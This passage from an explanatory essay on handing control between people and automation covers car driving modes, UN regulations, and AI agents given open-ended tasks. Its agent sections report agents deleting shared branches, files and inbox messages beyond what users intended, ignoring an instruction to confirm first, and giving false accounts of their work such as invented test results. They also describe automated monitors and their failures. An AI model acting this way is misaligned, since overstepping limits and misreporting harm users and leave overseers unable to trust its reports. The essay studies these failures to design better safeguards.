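Accidental cancellation therefore accounts for almost a fifth of the 579 crashes that remain after the exclusions. The drivers in these crashes got no warning, unlike the user of a Level 3 car. NHTSA studied 55 of the cases in detail, and in 43 of them the crash came less than five seconds after the override. A crash can follow this quickly because a car travelling at 110 km/h and pointing one degree away from its lane's direction drifts sideways by 53 centimetres every second. If it has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, it reaches the line in 1.6 seconds.

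NHTSA could not observe what the drivers believed, so it used what they and their cars did to infer that they were unaware. For the 510 more recent crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with videos and data logs for only some of them. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Nobody has counted how many drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident and corrected the car in time, so the figures don't show how likely a crash is after each accidental cancellation. They do show that partial overrides have ended in crashes on ordinary roads many times.

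In the other Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, lane-centring paused while the driver steered a little, then resumed by itself. Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. In its summary, it described "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

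Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that part of the remedy dealt with mode confusion. Drivers could choose a setting in which a single pull of the lever turned on both Autosteer and cruise control, and an accidental steering override turned both off. The car would then slow down noticeably, which should alert the driver that Autosteer was off.

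This repair is sensible because it replaces a silent, partial change with a complete one that the driver can feel. But it was not the default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find the setting in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it even while driving.

In its preliminary analysis, NHTSA found 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy, five of them after an accidental override. The letter doesn't say whether those five drivers had chosen the new setting, so the crashes can't show whether the setting works. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars as remedied by January 2026. Those cars received the software, but some could still have the old behaviour switched on.

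### Taking over by accident

Drivers can switch a car back to manual driving without meaning to. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), 16 American drivers, 12 of them in Teslas, described how they made sense of their cars' behaviour. One said that most of his changes back to manual driving were accidental, because he tapped the brake by reflex when he entered a corner. Another said that barely touching the pedal was enough to cause the change.

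The first driver also described a conflict between two uses of the steering wheel. The car checked that he was paying attention by sensing a slight pull on the wheel, so he rested an elbow on the armrest to keep the pull constant. If he flinched and pulled harder, he took over the steering without meaning to. For the whole journey, he had to pull hard enough to show he was paying attention but not so hard that he took over. A camera or a touch sensor could check his attention separately, so that he would need to turn the wheel only when he wanted to steer.

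One driver told Perry and Ammari that the system had never handed back control without a reason she could understand, while others found the changes abrupt or frightening. The researchers interviewed only 16 people, 13 of them men, and recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, where they were likely to meet enthusiasts. They were studying drivers' theories about software and did not count disengagements. The interviews help show how accidental changes come about, but not how common they are.

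### Checking an interface before anyone drives it

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for finding such faults by analysis. The designer describes the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that move it from one to another, and then describes what a user can know about those states from the display and the manual. Combining the two descriptions gives every possible pairing of the machine's state with the state the user thinks it is in. A computer can search these for pairings that the user could reach and that would lead to mistakes in the task.

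Suppose a car has five states and the following display.

| State | Who steers and brakes | Who must watch the road | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Driver | No light |
| Assisted | Car | Driver | Green light |
| Self-driving | Car | Car | Green light |
| Request pending | Car | Car, while the driver must respond | Amber light and chime |
| Stopping | Car | Car | Red light and chime |

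The driver presses a button to enter assisted driving or self-driving. If self-driving reaches its limit, the car issues a takeover request. If she takes the wheel, the car returns to manual driving; otherwise, it stops by itself. The designers also chose to have a light steering input during self-driving switch the car to assisted driving, assuming that anyone who touches the wheel wants to be involved.

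The car can be in any of five states, and the driver can believe it is in any of the five, which makes 25 pairs. The driver is right in five of them. The search starts with the car in manual and the driver aware of it, and follows the arrows from there.

| What happens | State of the car | What she believes | Who is watching the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sets off | Manual | Manual | She is |
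| She presses the self-driving button | Self-driving | Self-driving | The car is |
| Her book nudges the wheel | Assisted | Self-driving | Nobody who is supposed to |

The last row shows the fault. The light is still green, so she could not tell, even from a careful look at the dashboard, that watching the road is now her job. The nudge has also taken away the takeover request and controlled stop that self-driving provides. Assisted driving has neither, because its designers assumed that she would be watching. If the lane markings run out, the chime she is relying on may never sound.

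A simple rule catches the first part of the problem. For any two states *s* and *t*:

if display(*s*) = display(*t*), then duty(*s*) = duty(*t*)

Two states may look the same only if the driver has the same job in both. The assisted and self-driving states look the same but give the driver different jobs, so the designers change the self-driving light to turquoise. Each display then corresponds to only one job.

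The car is still unsafe, because she is reading. A second search should assume that she notices only her own deliberate actions and signals she could hear or feel while reading. On that assumption, the nudge still leads to the bad pair, because she doesn't see the green light. Changing the light's colour can't fix this, so the designers have to remove the arrow, and a light touch should leave the car in self-driving. To reach assisted driving, she should have to press its button, hear that she must now watch the road, and confirm that she will.

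The designers then have to run the search again, because a repair can create a new fault, as this one does. If the car ignores light inputs, the driver may touch the wheel and wrongly think she has taken over.

### The throttle that did nothing

This happened to one of van der Ploeg and colleagues' test drivers. He had switched on Personal Pilot in slow traffic, and within seconds the cars ahead pulled away and the system prompted him to take over. He was already in the middle of his lane and the gap in front was growing, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor. The car did not respond because his hands were only resting on the wheel, and the pedal worked only when the car detected a firm grip. He worked out the problem, gripped the wheel and drove on.

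The car was following the rules, since UN Regulation 157 lets a driver switch off the system with the accelerator only while holding the steering wheel. The requirement makes sense, because a driver can press a pedal by accident. But the car didn't tell the driver about it when he pressed the accelerator. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a spoken or other audible message could have told him that he also had to grip the wheel. This mistake is usually less dangerous than the one with the book, because both the driver and the car are monitoring the road. But a second or two without acceleration could matter on a motorway if a lorry is coming up quickly from behind.

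The Dutch researchers used a method similar to Degani and Heymann's. They drew the BMW's states and the arrows between them from the owner's manual, listed the ways a driver could miss or misread each signal, and then tested two of the changes between states on the road. Their diagram turned out to be wrong. They had understood from the manual that the car would move from ordinary assistance to its hands-free version automatically, but it showed that the hands-free version was ready and switched to it when the driver let go of the wheel. According to the manual, the steering wheel would also show green lights during assisted driving, but in the test car it lit up only for takeover requests.

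A formal check is limited mainly by how accurately it describes the user. If the manual is vague or the user has never opened it, her real beliefs will differ from those in the model. The check also can't estimate how many people will overlook a light. Road tests can fill some of these gaps, but a test with one car and a handful of drivers won't find every problem. Other drivers in the same tests responded to the BMW's request without difficulty, apparently because they had no urgent reason to accelerate.

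### Rules for a display

The accidents, the crash data and the worked example support five rules. UN regulations already contain versions of some of them.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | UN provision or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One unmistakable sign of who is in control | The same green light for two duties | Regulation 157 requires a status signal that the driver can see in her peripheral vision |
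| Deliberate entry and exit | The nudge from the book | Regulation 157 requires protection against switching off by accident |
| Confirmation of every change | The BMW's silent accelerator | A 2026 proposal would tell the user when a handback has been cancelled, and why |
| No silent partial transfer | Eastern 401, Aeroflot 593, Autosteer | Regulation 157 forbids an automatic switch to continuous assistance |
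| A signal for people outside | Police who see a driver reading | A draft regulation on marker lamps |

The sign should tell the driver whether she has to watch the road. Many dashboards instead show which features are on, so she has to work out from a row of symbols what she must do. For their Level 3 systems, Mercedes-Benz and BMW use turquoise light on the steering wheel, where she would put her hands to take over.

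The sign also has to stay on. In May 2026 the Netherlands, Britain and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance on this for the new UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would continuously show the information a user needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting, a symbol or a change in the dashboard's colour, and a message that disappears after three seconds would not be enough.

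Letting drivers deliberately switch the system off is harder to get right than letting them switch it on. If the threshold for steering is too low, a knee or a book can switch the system off by accident, but if it is too high, a driver who needs to swerve around a child has to struggle to turn the wheel. Regulation 157 requires a threshold that combines force with duration, which helps because an accidental nudge is usually brief.

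Another approach is to disable the wheel and pedals while the car drives itself. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, gives disabling the manual controls as an example of the safeguards against misuse in the new UN rules. That suits a car whose passengers have no duty to drive. In the woman's car, it would stop her from correcting a mistake the software hasn't detected.

In autumn 2026, Canada and others proposed a more careful handback that comes close to the pilots' spoken routine. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposals, the car would signal the start of a handback with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and keep signalling until the handback was complete or cancelled. The signals would become stronger if the driver was slow to respond and weaker once she was taking part. If she had to act immediately, they would have to include something she could feel.

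If the car cancelled the handback because she wasn't ready, it would promptly tell her so and explain why. Without that message, she might hold the wheel thinking she was driving. An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handback, so she would have no reason to think that control had already begun to pass to her.

There is reasonable evidence that breaking these rules causes harm, but much less that following them prevents it. Tesla's recall is the closest thing to a large trial, but we can learn little from it because the new setting was optional. A carmaker could learn more by randomly assigning the two settings to a few hundred thousand cars and comparing how often the cars in each group leave their lane after an override.

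### When self-driving falls back to assisted driving

In December 2025 Germany and Britain proposed letting an automated driving system fall back to assisted driving, according to the list of documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The proposal would allow, in some form, the transition that caused the trouble in the example.

When a self-driving car hands control back to the driver, there is a good case for switching to assisted driving rather than straight to manual. Drivers steer unsteadily for some time after a handback, and assistance would keep the car in its lane while they readjust. Many drivers would probably switch on assistance a few seconds later anyway.

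Assisted and automated driving feel almost identical, but the driver's duties differ. United Nations Regulation 171 states that drivers using assisted driving "always remain responsible" for controlling the vehicle. If the car had switched from automated to assisted driving, a driver who looked up, saw it still steering smoothly and went back to her book would unknowingly neglect her duty to watch the road. In Britain she would also lose her immunity.

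Even specialists can confuse driver assistance with automated driving. Inside Global Tech lists Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated driving, among the rules for driver assistance.

Under the cautious approach of Regulation 157, when the system switches off, the car may not move automatically to any function that continuously steers or controls the speed. It may only give corrective steering help that fades as the driver gets used to the task. The newer global rules have not settled the question. In May 2026 the UN working group listed transitions from self-driving to assisted driving among the existing items to amend or improve, and they are also on the programme for its next phase. That phase is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to produce draft proposals by January 2029.

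A fallback to assisted driving seems acceptable if the car first asks the driver to take over, checks that she is ready, and tells her that it will keep helping with the steering but that she must now watch the road. The car would change mode only after she confirmed this. It should never drop to assisted driving because she brushed the wheel or failed to answer a takeover request, since then nobody might be watching the road.

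### Lamps for people outside

Other people on the road can also be wrong about who is driving. A police officer who sees a woman reading at the wheel can't tell whether she is legally using a self-driving feature or failing to supervise a Level 2 system. An officer directing traffic may signal to a person at the wheel who isn't looking, when the software needs to detect the signal.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have added turquoise marker lights to the front and rear of cars with Level 3 systems, in line with an SAE standard. UN experts now have a first draft of a regulation for such lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft would require cars fitted with the lamps to have them at the front and rear, and would make side lamps optional. The lamps would switch on automatically only in countries that require them.

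In October 2026 Japan also proposed that the lamps shine steadily, except for dimming at night, and that a lamp go out while the indicator on the same side is flashing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan wants the draft finished without delay, but that the European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about turquoise.

Japan cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was driving itself. The surveys show that the lamps would be popular, but they aren't evidence that the lamps would make anyone safer. Pedestrians may not need them much. In a 2016 field study, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and most people crossed in front of the apparently empty car much as they would with any other. The lamps might also lead some drivers to cut in front of a marked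 car because they expect it to give way.

The lamps are easier to justify where the law depends on which mode the car is in, as it does for the police officer. To be useful there, a lamp should stay on during a takeover request and a controlled stop, because the car is still driving, and be off during assisted driving. If carmakers used it for both automated and assisted driving, the officer would face the same problem as the driver with the green light.

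## Whether an activity can be defined well enough to let go of it

A person can know exactly who is in control and still be surprised by what the system does, because the job it was set up to do differs from the one the person had in mind. Before the activity can be handed over, someone has to settle the goal, the limits, the actions the system may take, when it must stop and what it must report. The person then has to stop steering, since someone who keeps correcting the system hasn't really handed the activity over.

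The woman on the motorway settles very little of this herself, because the carmaker has done it for her. The carmaker can afford that work because motorway driving is much the same every time, so engineers can define it once and sell the definition with every car. They still miss things, as they did when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones.

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other programs. Its maker can't know whether a user will want a holiday booked or a folder tidied, so the maker sells a general tool and leaves the user to set much of the activity's boundary. She is closer to the commander who sets where and for how long a weapon operates, except that she may type one sentence and not notice how many choices she has left open.

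### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman worked on this problem years before language models could use a computer. They borrowed an idea from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and trained players work out the details. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype "playbook" for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions.

The operator first picks one of three missions, such as "Airfield Denial". The software has a template for it, with phases for flying in, attacking and flying out. She must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then press "Finish Plan" and let the planning software fill in the rest, or add more detail, such as which aircraft to use or that they fly in formation. If her requirements can't be met, for example because the aircraft lack the fuel to reach the target, the software reports this. A workable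 plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections.

Miller lists five ways to delegate, each with a matching duty for whoever receives the job. The examples here come from office work.

| What the supervisor gives | Example | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Make every contract easy to find" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Sort the files by year, then by client" | Follow the plan, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
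| Things to avoid | "Don't delete anything" | Avoid them, or report that it can't |
| Things to achieve on the way | "Create a folder for contracts" | Achieve them, or report that it can't |
| A policy | "Safety matters more than saving space" | Get the best result by that standard |

The prototype handled only plans and things to achieve along the way. Miller thought the same design could also support goals and things to avoid, and described a separate system for policies. In this scheme, the supervisor hands over control at a definite moment by delegating, which sets a window within which the subordinate may act. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome.

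Delegation works only if the name of a play means the same thing to the person and the automation. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation requires a shared model of the task, with large tasks broken down into smaller ones.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports the main experiments, in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. They could steer robots from point to point or call plays such as patrolling a border. In the first experiment, access to plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays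 and manual steering, though this took slightly more mental effort.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how general a command could be and how many robots it could cover. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, suggests that choosing among more options takes effort that a busy supervisor can't spare. Participants did report a higher workload with eight robots. Furukawa also ran 1,000 simulated trials for each interface and team size, and the most flexible interface again produced a high workload, especially with eight robots. But Furukawa built the simulation on the assumptions that more options take longer to choose from and that larger teams need more intervention, so it adds little independent support.

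More recent evidence from aviation concerns preference more than performance. In a 2021 study, Tokadlı and colleagues had twenty pilots try a playbook for single-pilot flight with an autonomous teammate. The pilots preferred using the playbook to work with the teammate.

These results support letting a person choose how much to specify, as long as she isn't supervising too much at once. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, because the games had a fixed goal and somebody had written the plays beforehand. A language model is useful because it can attempt tasks that nobody has written a play for, but those tasks lack the shared definition that the playbook relied on.

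### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by what the user has to do. It treats the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer could use the same model at any level. The last column of the table applies the clean-switch test to these levels.

| User's role | Who does the work | How the user can step in | Is there a clean switch? |
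|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with help on request | She is already in charge | No, because she never lets go |
| Collaborator | Both, often at the same time | She can take over the agent's work at any time | Only for parts that one of them does alone |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks for her advice | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly | Not really, because she keeps redirecting it |
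| Approver | The agent, which stops when it is stuck or needs a signature | She answers, approves or refuses | Yes, between stops |
| Observer | The agent alone | She has only an emergency off-switch | Yes |

The observer's role has the clearest switch, but Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents that users only observe may outweigh the benefits in most cases. An off-switch also ends the agent's control without leaving the task in a state the user can take over. If she presses it while the agent is reorganising files, she may find half of them in the old layout and half in the new one.

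The approver is in much the same position as the fallback user of a Level 3 car, who doesn't have to watch but must respond when the system needs her. The main difference is that an agent that needs a password at two in the morning can usually wait until breakfast, while a car approaching a crash scene can't wait. Much of the case against handing an activity back partway through therefore doesn't apply to office work, unless waiting does harm, as it would if the agent had taken an online shop offline to update it.

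Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when a collaborator wants to take over. A sensible agent would first finish or undo any partial changes, then show what is unfinished and confirm that it has stopped. An emergency stop would have to skip the first step.

There is little evidence about how people manage such takeovers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it would do in response. One would expect this if users don't know where the activity ends.

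### Tidying a shared folder

Suppose an office manager at a small charity shares a folder of 1,200 files with five colleagues. She types "Tidy up the shared folder" and goes home.

The agent finds two versions of the budget and deletes the older one, which is the version the trustees approved. It gives the photographs consistent names, which breaks the links in the newsletter. It moves a colleague's half-written grant application to a folder called "Old drafts". Each of these is a reasonable way to tidy a folder, and the agent never leaves the folder she gave it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that did more than users expected while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use.

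Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

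The office manager could instead have written a bounded request.

| Part of the request | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move files that nobody has changed for two years into a new folder called Archive |
| Limits | Leave the Payroll and Legal folders alone |
| Permitted actions | Create folders and move files, but don't delete, rename or edit anything |
| Stopping conditions | Stop at 8 p.m., or after five failed moves in a row |
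| Report | List each file you moved, with its old and new location, and each old file you left, with the reason |

This takes her a minute or two longer, and after that she has no reason to watch. The result can still be bad. For example, the charity's insurance certificate goes into Archive because it hasn't changed for three years, although it is still in force. Her rule caused that mistake, not the agent, but it does little harm because the file still exists and the list shows where it came from. The specification doesn't have to be perfect when the permitted actions are easy to undo.

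Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make a similar distinction between changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft, and changes that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or an official filing. They point out that how hard a change is to reverse depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a manager's approval doesn't make a deleted file easier to recover.

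Writing a limit down also doesn't enforce it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, one cause was that the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the instruction had dropped out of its working context during a long session. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

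So software has to enforce the important limits, regardless of what the agent says. This is difficult partly because, on many computers, the permission that lets a program move a file out of a folder also lets it delete the file, so the office manager can't forbid deletion just by changing the folder's settings. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the general commands it could use to do the same thing.

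### Whether people check what they approve

Many agents handle a vague request by asking the user to approve actions as they go, but this helps only if she reads what she is approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve them without looking. A better test is how users respond to unsafe commands.

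Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their approval would have made almost no difference.

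The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made them worse, but they did badly from the start. They knew they were in a test environment and had none of their own work to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. Still, neither point easily explains so large a gap.

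The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention when they see the whole job at once. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, so they may reject it out of preference rather than because they spotted a danger. Nobody has tested this by hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) separates the two kinds of involvement by having users first edit an agent's plan and then oversee each step, but it used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models.

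Anthropic's automated check has trouble judging what a vague request authorises. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

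Yan tested whether people do better by setting rules beforehand. The 113 participants, who had no software background, all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some approved every action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

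The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

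The experiment is only limited evidence that users can't draw a boundary in advance, because its categories were very broad. Spending, sending and deleting each included actions the task required and actions that went beyond it. A rule of "never delete" would have blocked both, so "ask" was often a sensible answer. The office manager's request is more precise than any of these rules. The experiment shows that people don't get a useful boundary from four general questions, but it didn't test how they would do with a boundary made for one task.

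The two studies also disagree about how well people review actions compared with an automated check. Yan's participants blocked somewhat more than the automated reviewer when they approved each action, while Anthropic's testers did far worse than the automated check. Yan's prompts described 18 everyday actions in plain language, whereas a coding agent's prompts contain technical commands and can number in the hundreds. Approval prompts may therefore be an effective safeguard when they are few and easy to read, even if they aren't when they are numerous and technical.

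### Interruptions and experience

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving individual actions. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to an extract posted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

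Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more emphasis on how small the rise in interruptions is. The data fit both readings. They include how often users stepped in but not how often users should have, so they can't show whether experienced users are supervising well or have just become comfortable.

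Past approvals are also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a wish to keep working, and that some systems use earlier decisions to predict or adjust later permissions. A hurried approval could therefore widen the agent's powers later without anyone deciding that it should.

The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. If its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead. This is similar to a car's takeover request followed by a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it gives the activity a definite end that the user didn't have to specify.

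### A true account at the end

A driver who takes the wheel can look at the road, but the office manager can't inspect the folder file by file when she comes back the next morning, so she depends on the agent's account of what it did.

Suppose the agent has moved 672 old files and left 500 because somebody changed them recently. It also left 20 old files that were in Payroll and Legal, and couldn't move another 8 because colleagues had them open. A report that says only "Moved 672 old files to Archive" is true, but a colleague who looks in Archive for one of the other 28 old files may conclude that it no longer exists. A good report lists what is unfinished, and the manager can quickly check this one because the four numbers must add up to 1,200.

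Agents often fail to give such an account. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 cases in which an agent had done harm or someone had shown how it could. Where they knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People chose which cases to publish, so the figures don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work, but the cases do show that an agent's silence about problems is weak evidence that it succeeded.

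It is safer to get the account of what an agent did from something other than the agent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that records the effects of each command and holds all changes in a temporary copy until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. In eight, the agent saw the damage in the record and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes were still in the temporary copy, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to step in less.

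With such a system, the handback happens when the user accepts the changes, not when the agent stops work. She could still accept them without looking, but judging one finished result with its real effects in front of her seems a better use of her attention than judging fifty separate commands. The method can't hold back an email or a payment, since these affect other people as soon as they leave the computer.

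### Whether limits can replace a definition

Some work is hard to define because people discover what they want only as they go. A user who asks an agent to find out why donations have fallen can't list the steps, and she may not recognise a complete answer. On this view, the activity has no clear boundary, so there is no clear point at which the user can let go of it, and she has to stay involved as a collaborator or consultant.

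But she can set limits on the agent without defining the task. She can let it read the donation records but change nothing, spend up to £50 on data, and work for four hours, after which it must stop and report whatever it has found. The work then has a start, an end, stated conditions and a set of permitted actions, so it is an activity in the full sense. She can let go of it completely, though she can't be sure the answer will be good.

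A spending cap limits what she can lose through purchases, and a time cap keeps a failing agent from running all night. Neither does much to prevent a single harmful act, such as sending the donors' addresses to the wrong person, which takes a second and costs nothing. Limits on actions matter most, but they are also the hardest to write because she has to anticipate the harmful action or rule out the whole category that contains it.

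Safin and Balta propose giving an agent narrower powers the more independently it works. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can run with almost no supervision, because it can't alter any official record. One that files contracts by itself could save far more work, but they think technical and legal obstacles make it the hardest to deploy. They offer this as a way to reason about designs and haven't measured it. It does fit the folder example, in which the manager could go home because the agent could only move things.

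Limits therefore clearly define what an agent doing open-ended work may control, but only partly define what it is meant to achieve. Within those limits, the agent can still misunderstand the job, waste the four hours or reach a false conclusion. That is acceptable when the worst result is a useless report. But when the task requires powers that can do serious harm, such as running a payroll, the user has to either specify the work closely or stay involved.

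Most users won't write a five-part request every time, and the results on standing rules suggest that general settings won't replace one. Makers can supply more of the boundary. Claude Code's automated check trusts only the project the user is working in unless she adds to the list. A maker could go further and sell "Archive old files" as a ready-made play, with deletion switched off and a full list at the end. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given set of tools, somewhat as regulators approve a driving feature for certain roads. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or the setting changed. Such changes would be rare for a car on a motorway, but an office agent could need a new certificate every week.

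## Who is blamed for harm near the moment of handover

Some harm will happen close to the moment of handover, however well a maker defines the activity. If responsibility moves with control all at once, the company is responsible for a crash just before the handback and the driver for one just after it. Researchers have tested whether ordinary people assign blame this way, and a few juries have decided real cases. Most of this evidence concerns cars that the driver had to supervise. When those cars crash, people put most of the blame on the driver, even when they accept that she was in a poor position to prevent the crash.

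### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver would have missed the pedestrian, but the second driver wrongly swerved into them. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

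When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no significant difference. In the first study, with 786 participants, the driver at fault got about 63 points more blame than the other driver. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more than the machine, by 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

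The table gives average ratings from the second study for stories in which nobody avoided the pedestrian. The two figures for the human are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Who drives and who monitors | Blame for the machine and its maker | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives, machine monitors | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine drives, person monitors | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Machine drives alone | 75.6 | Some |

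People seem to blame a machine less when a person could have stepped in. In the first study, participants gave a machine that drove at the pedestrian 68.0 points of blame when another machine was monitoring it and 57.2 when a person was, although it had done the same thing. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, so it may not apply to every kind of crash.

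The last row of the table gives the all-at-once view some support, because people blamed the machine most when it drove alone. They also put some blame on the occupant, who was only a passenger. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think passengers accept some responsibility by getting into the car. But participants also put some blame on the makers of ordinary cars, so they may just have been reluctant to answer zero.

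### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly avoid

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people consider the driver's ability when they assign blame. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In every story, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. The driver has been paying full attention in one story, and in the others has been looking for a podcast, reading news on the car's screen, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

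Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness on a 100-point scale, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But seeing a driver as less able to avoid the crash had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than the attentive driver (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5), and whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had just lost concentration made no significant difference. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. These gaps did not narrow significantly when the driver was less able to respond.

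Participants held even the attentive driver, who did what the car required, far more responsible than the manufacturer. They may have blamed distracted drivers for neglecting their duty to watch, which would be reasonable, but that doesn't explain their judgment of the attentive driver. A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about responsibility broadly, to cover its legal, causal and moral senses, so some participants may simply have been reporting what they thought the law was.

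Participants whose comments mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings assigned more responsibility to the manufacturer and less to the driver. Jurors who spend weeks hearing about a car's design might therefore divide blame differently from people who read a paragraph about a crash.

Neither experiment included a driver who had permission to look away but might have to take over. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no way to override the vehicle. The woman on the motorway is in between, because she has a steering wheel but may ignore it until the car signals her to take over. People might excuse her because she was told she could read, or blame her because the wheel was in front of her. Researchers could test this by describing the same crash to everyone and varying only whether the driver had permission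 to read and whether she had just taken the wheel.

### Benavides v. Tesla

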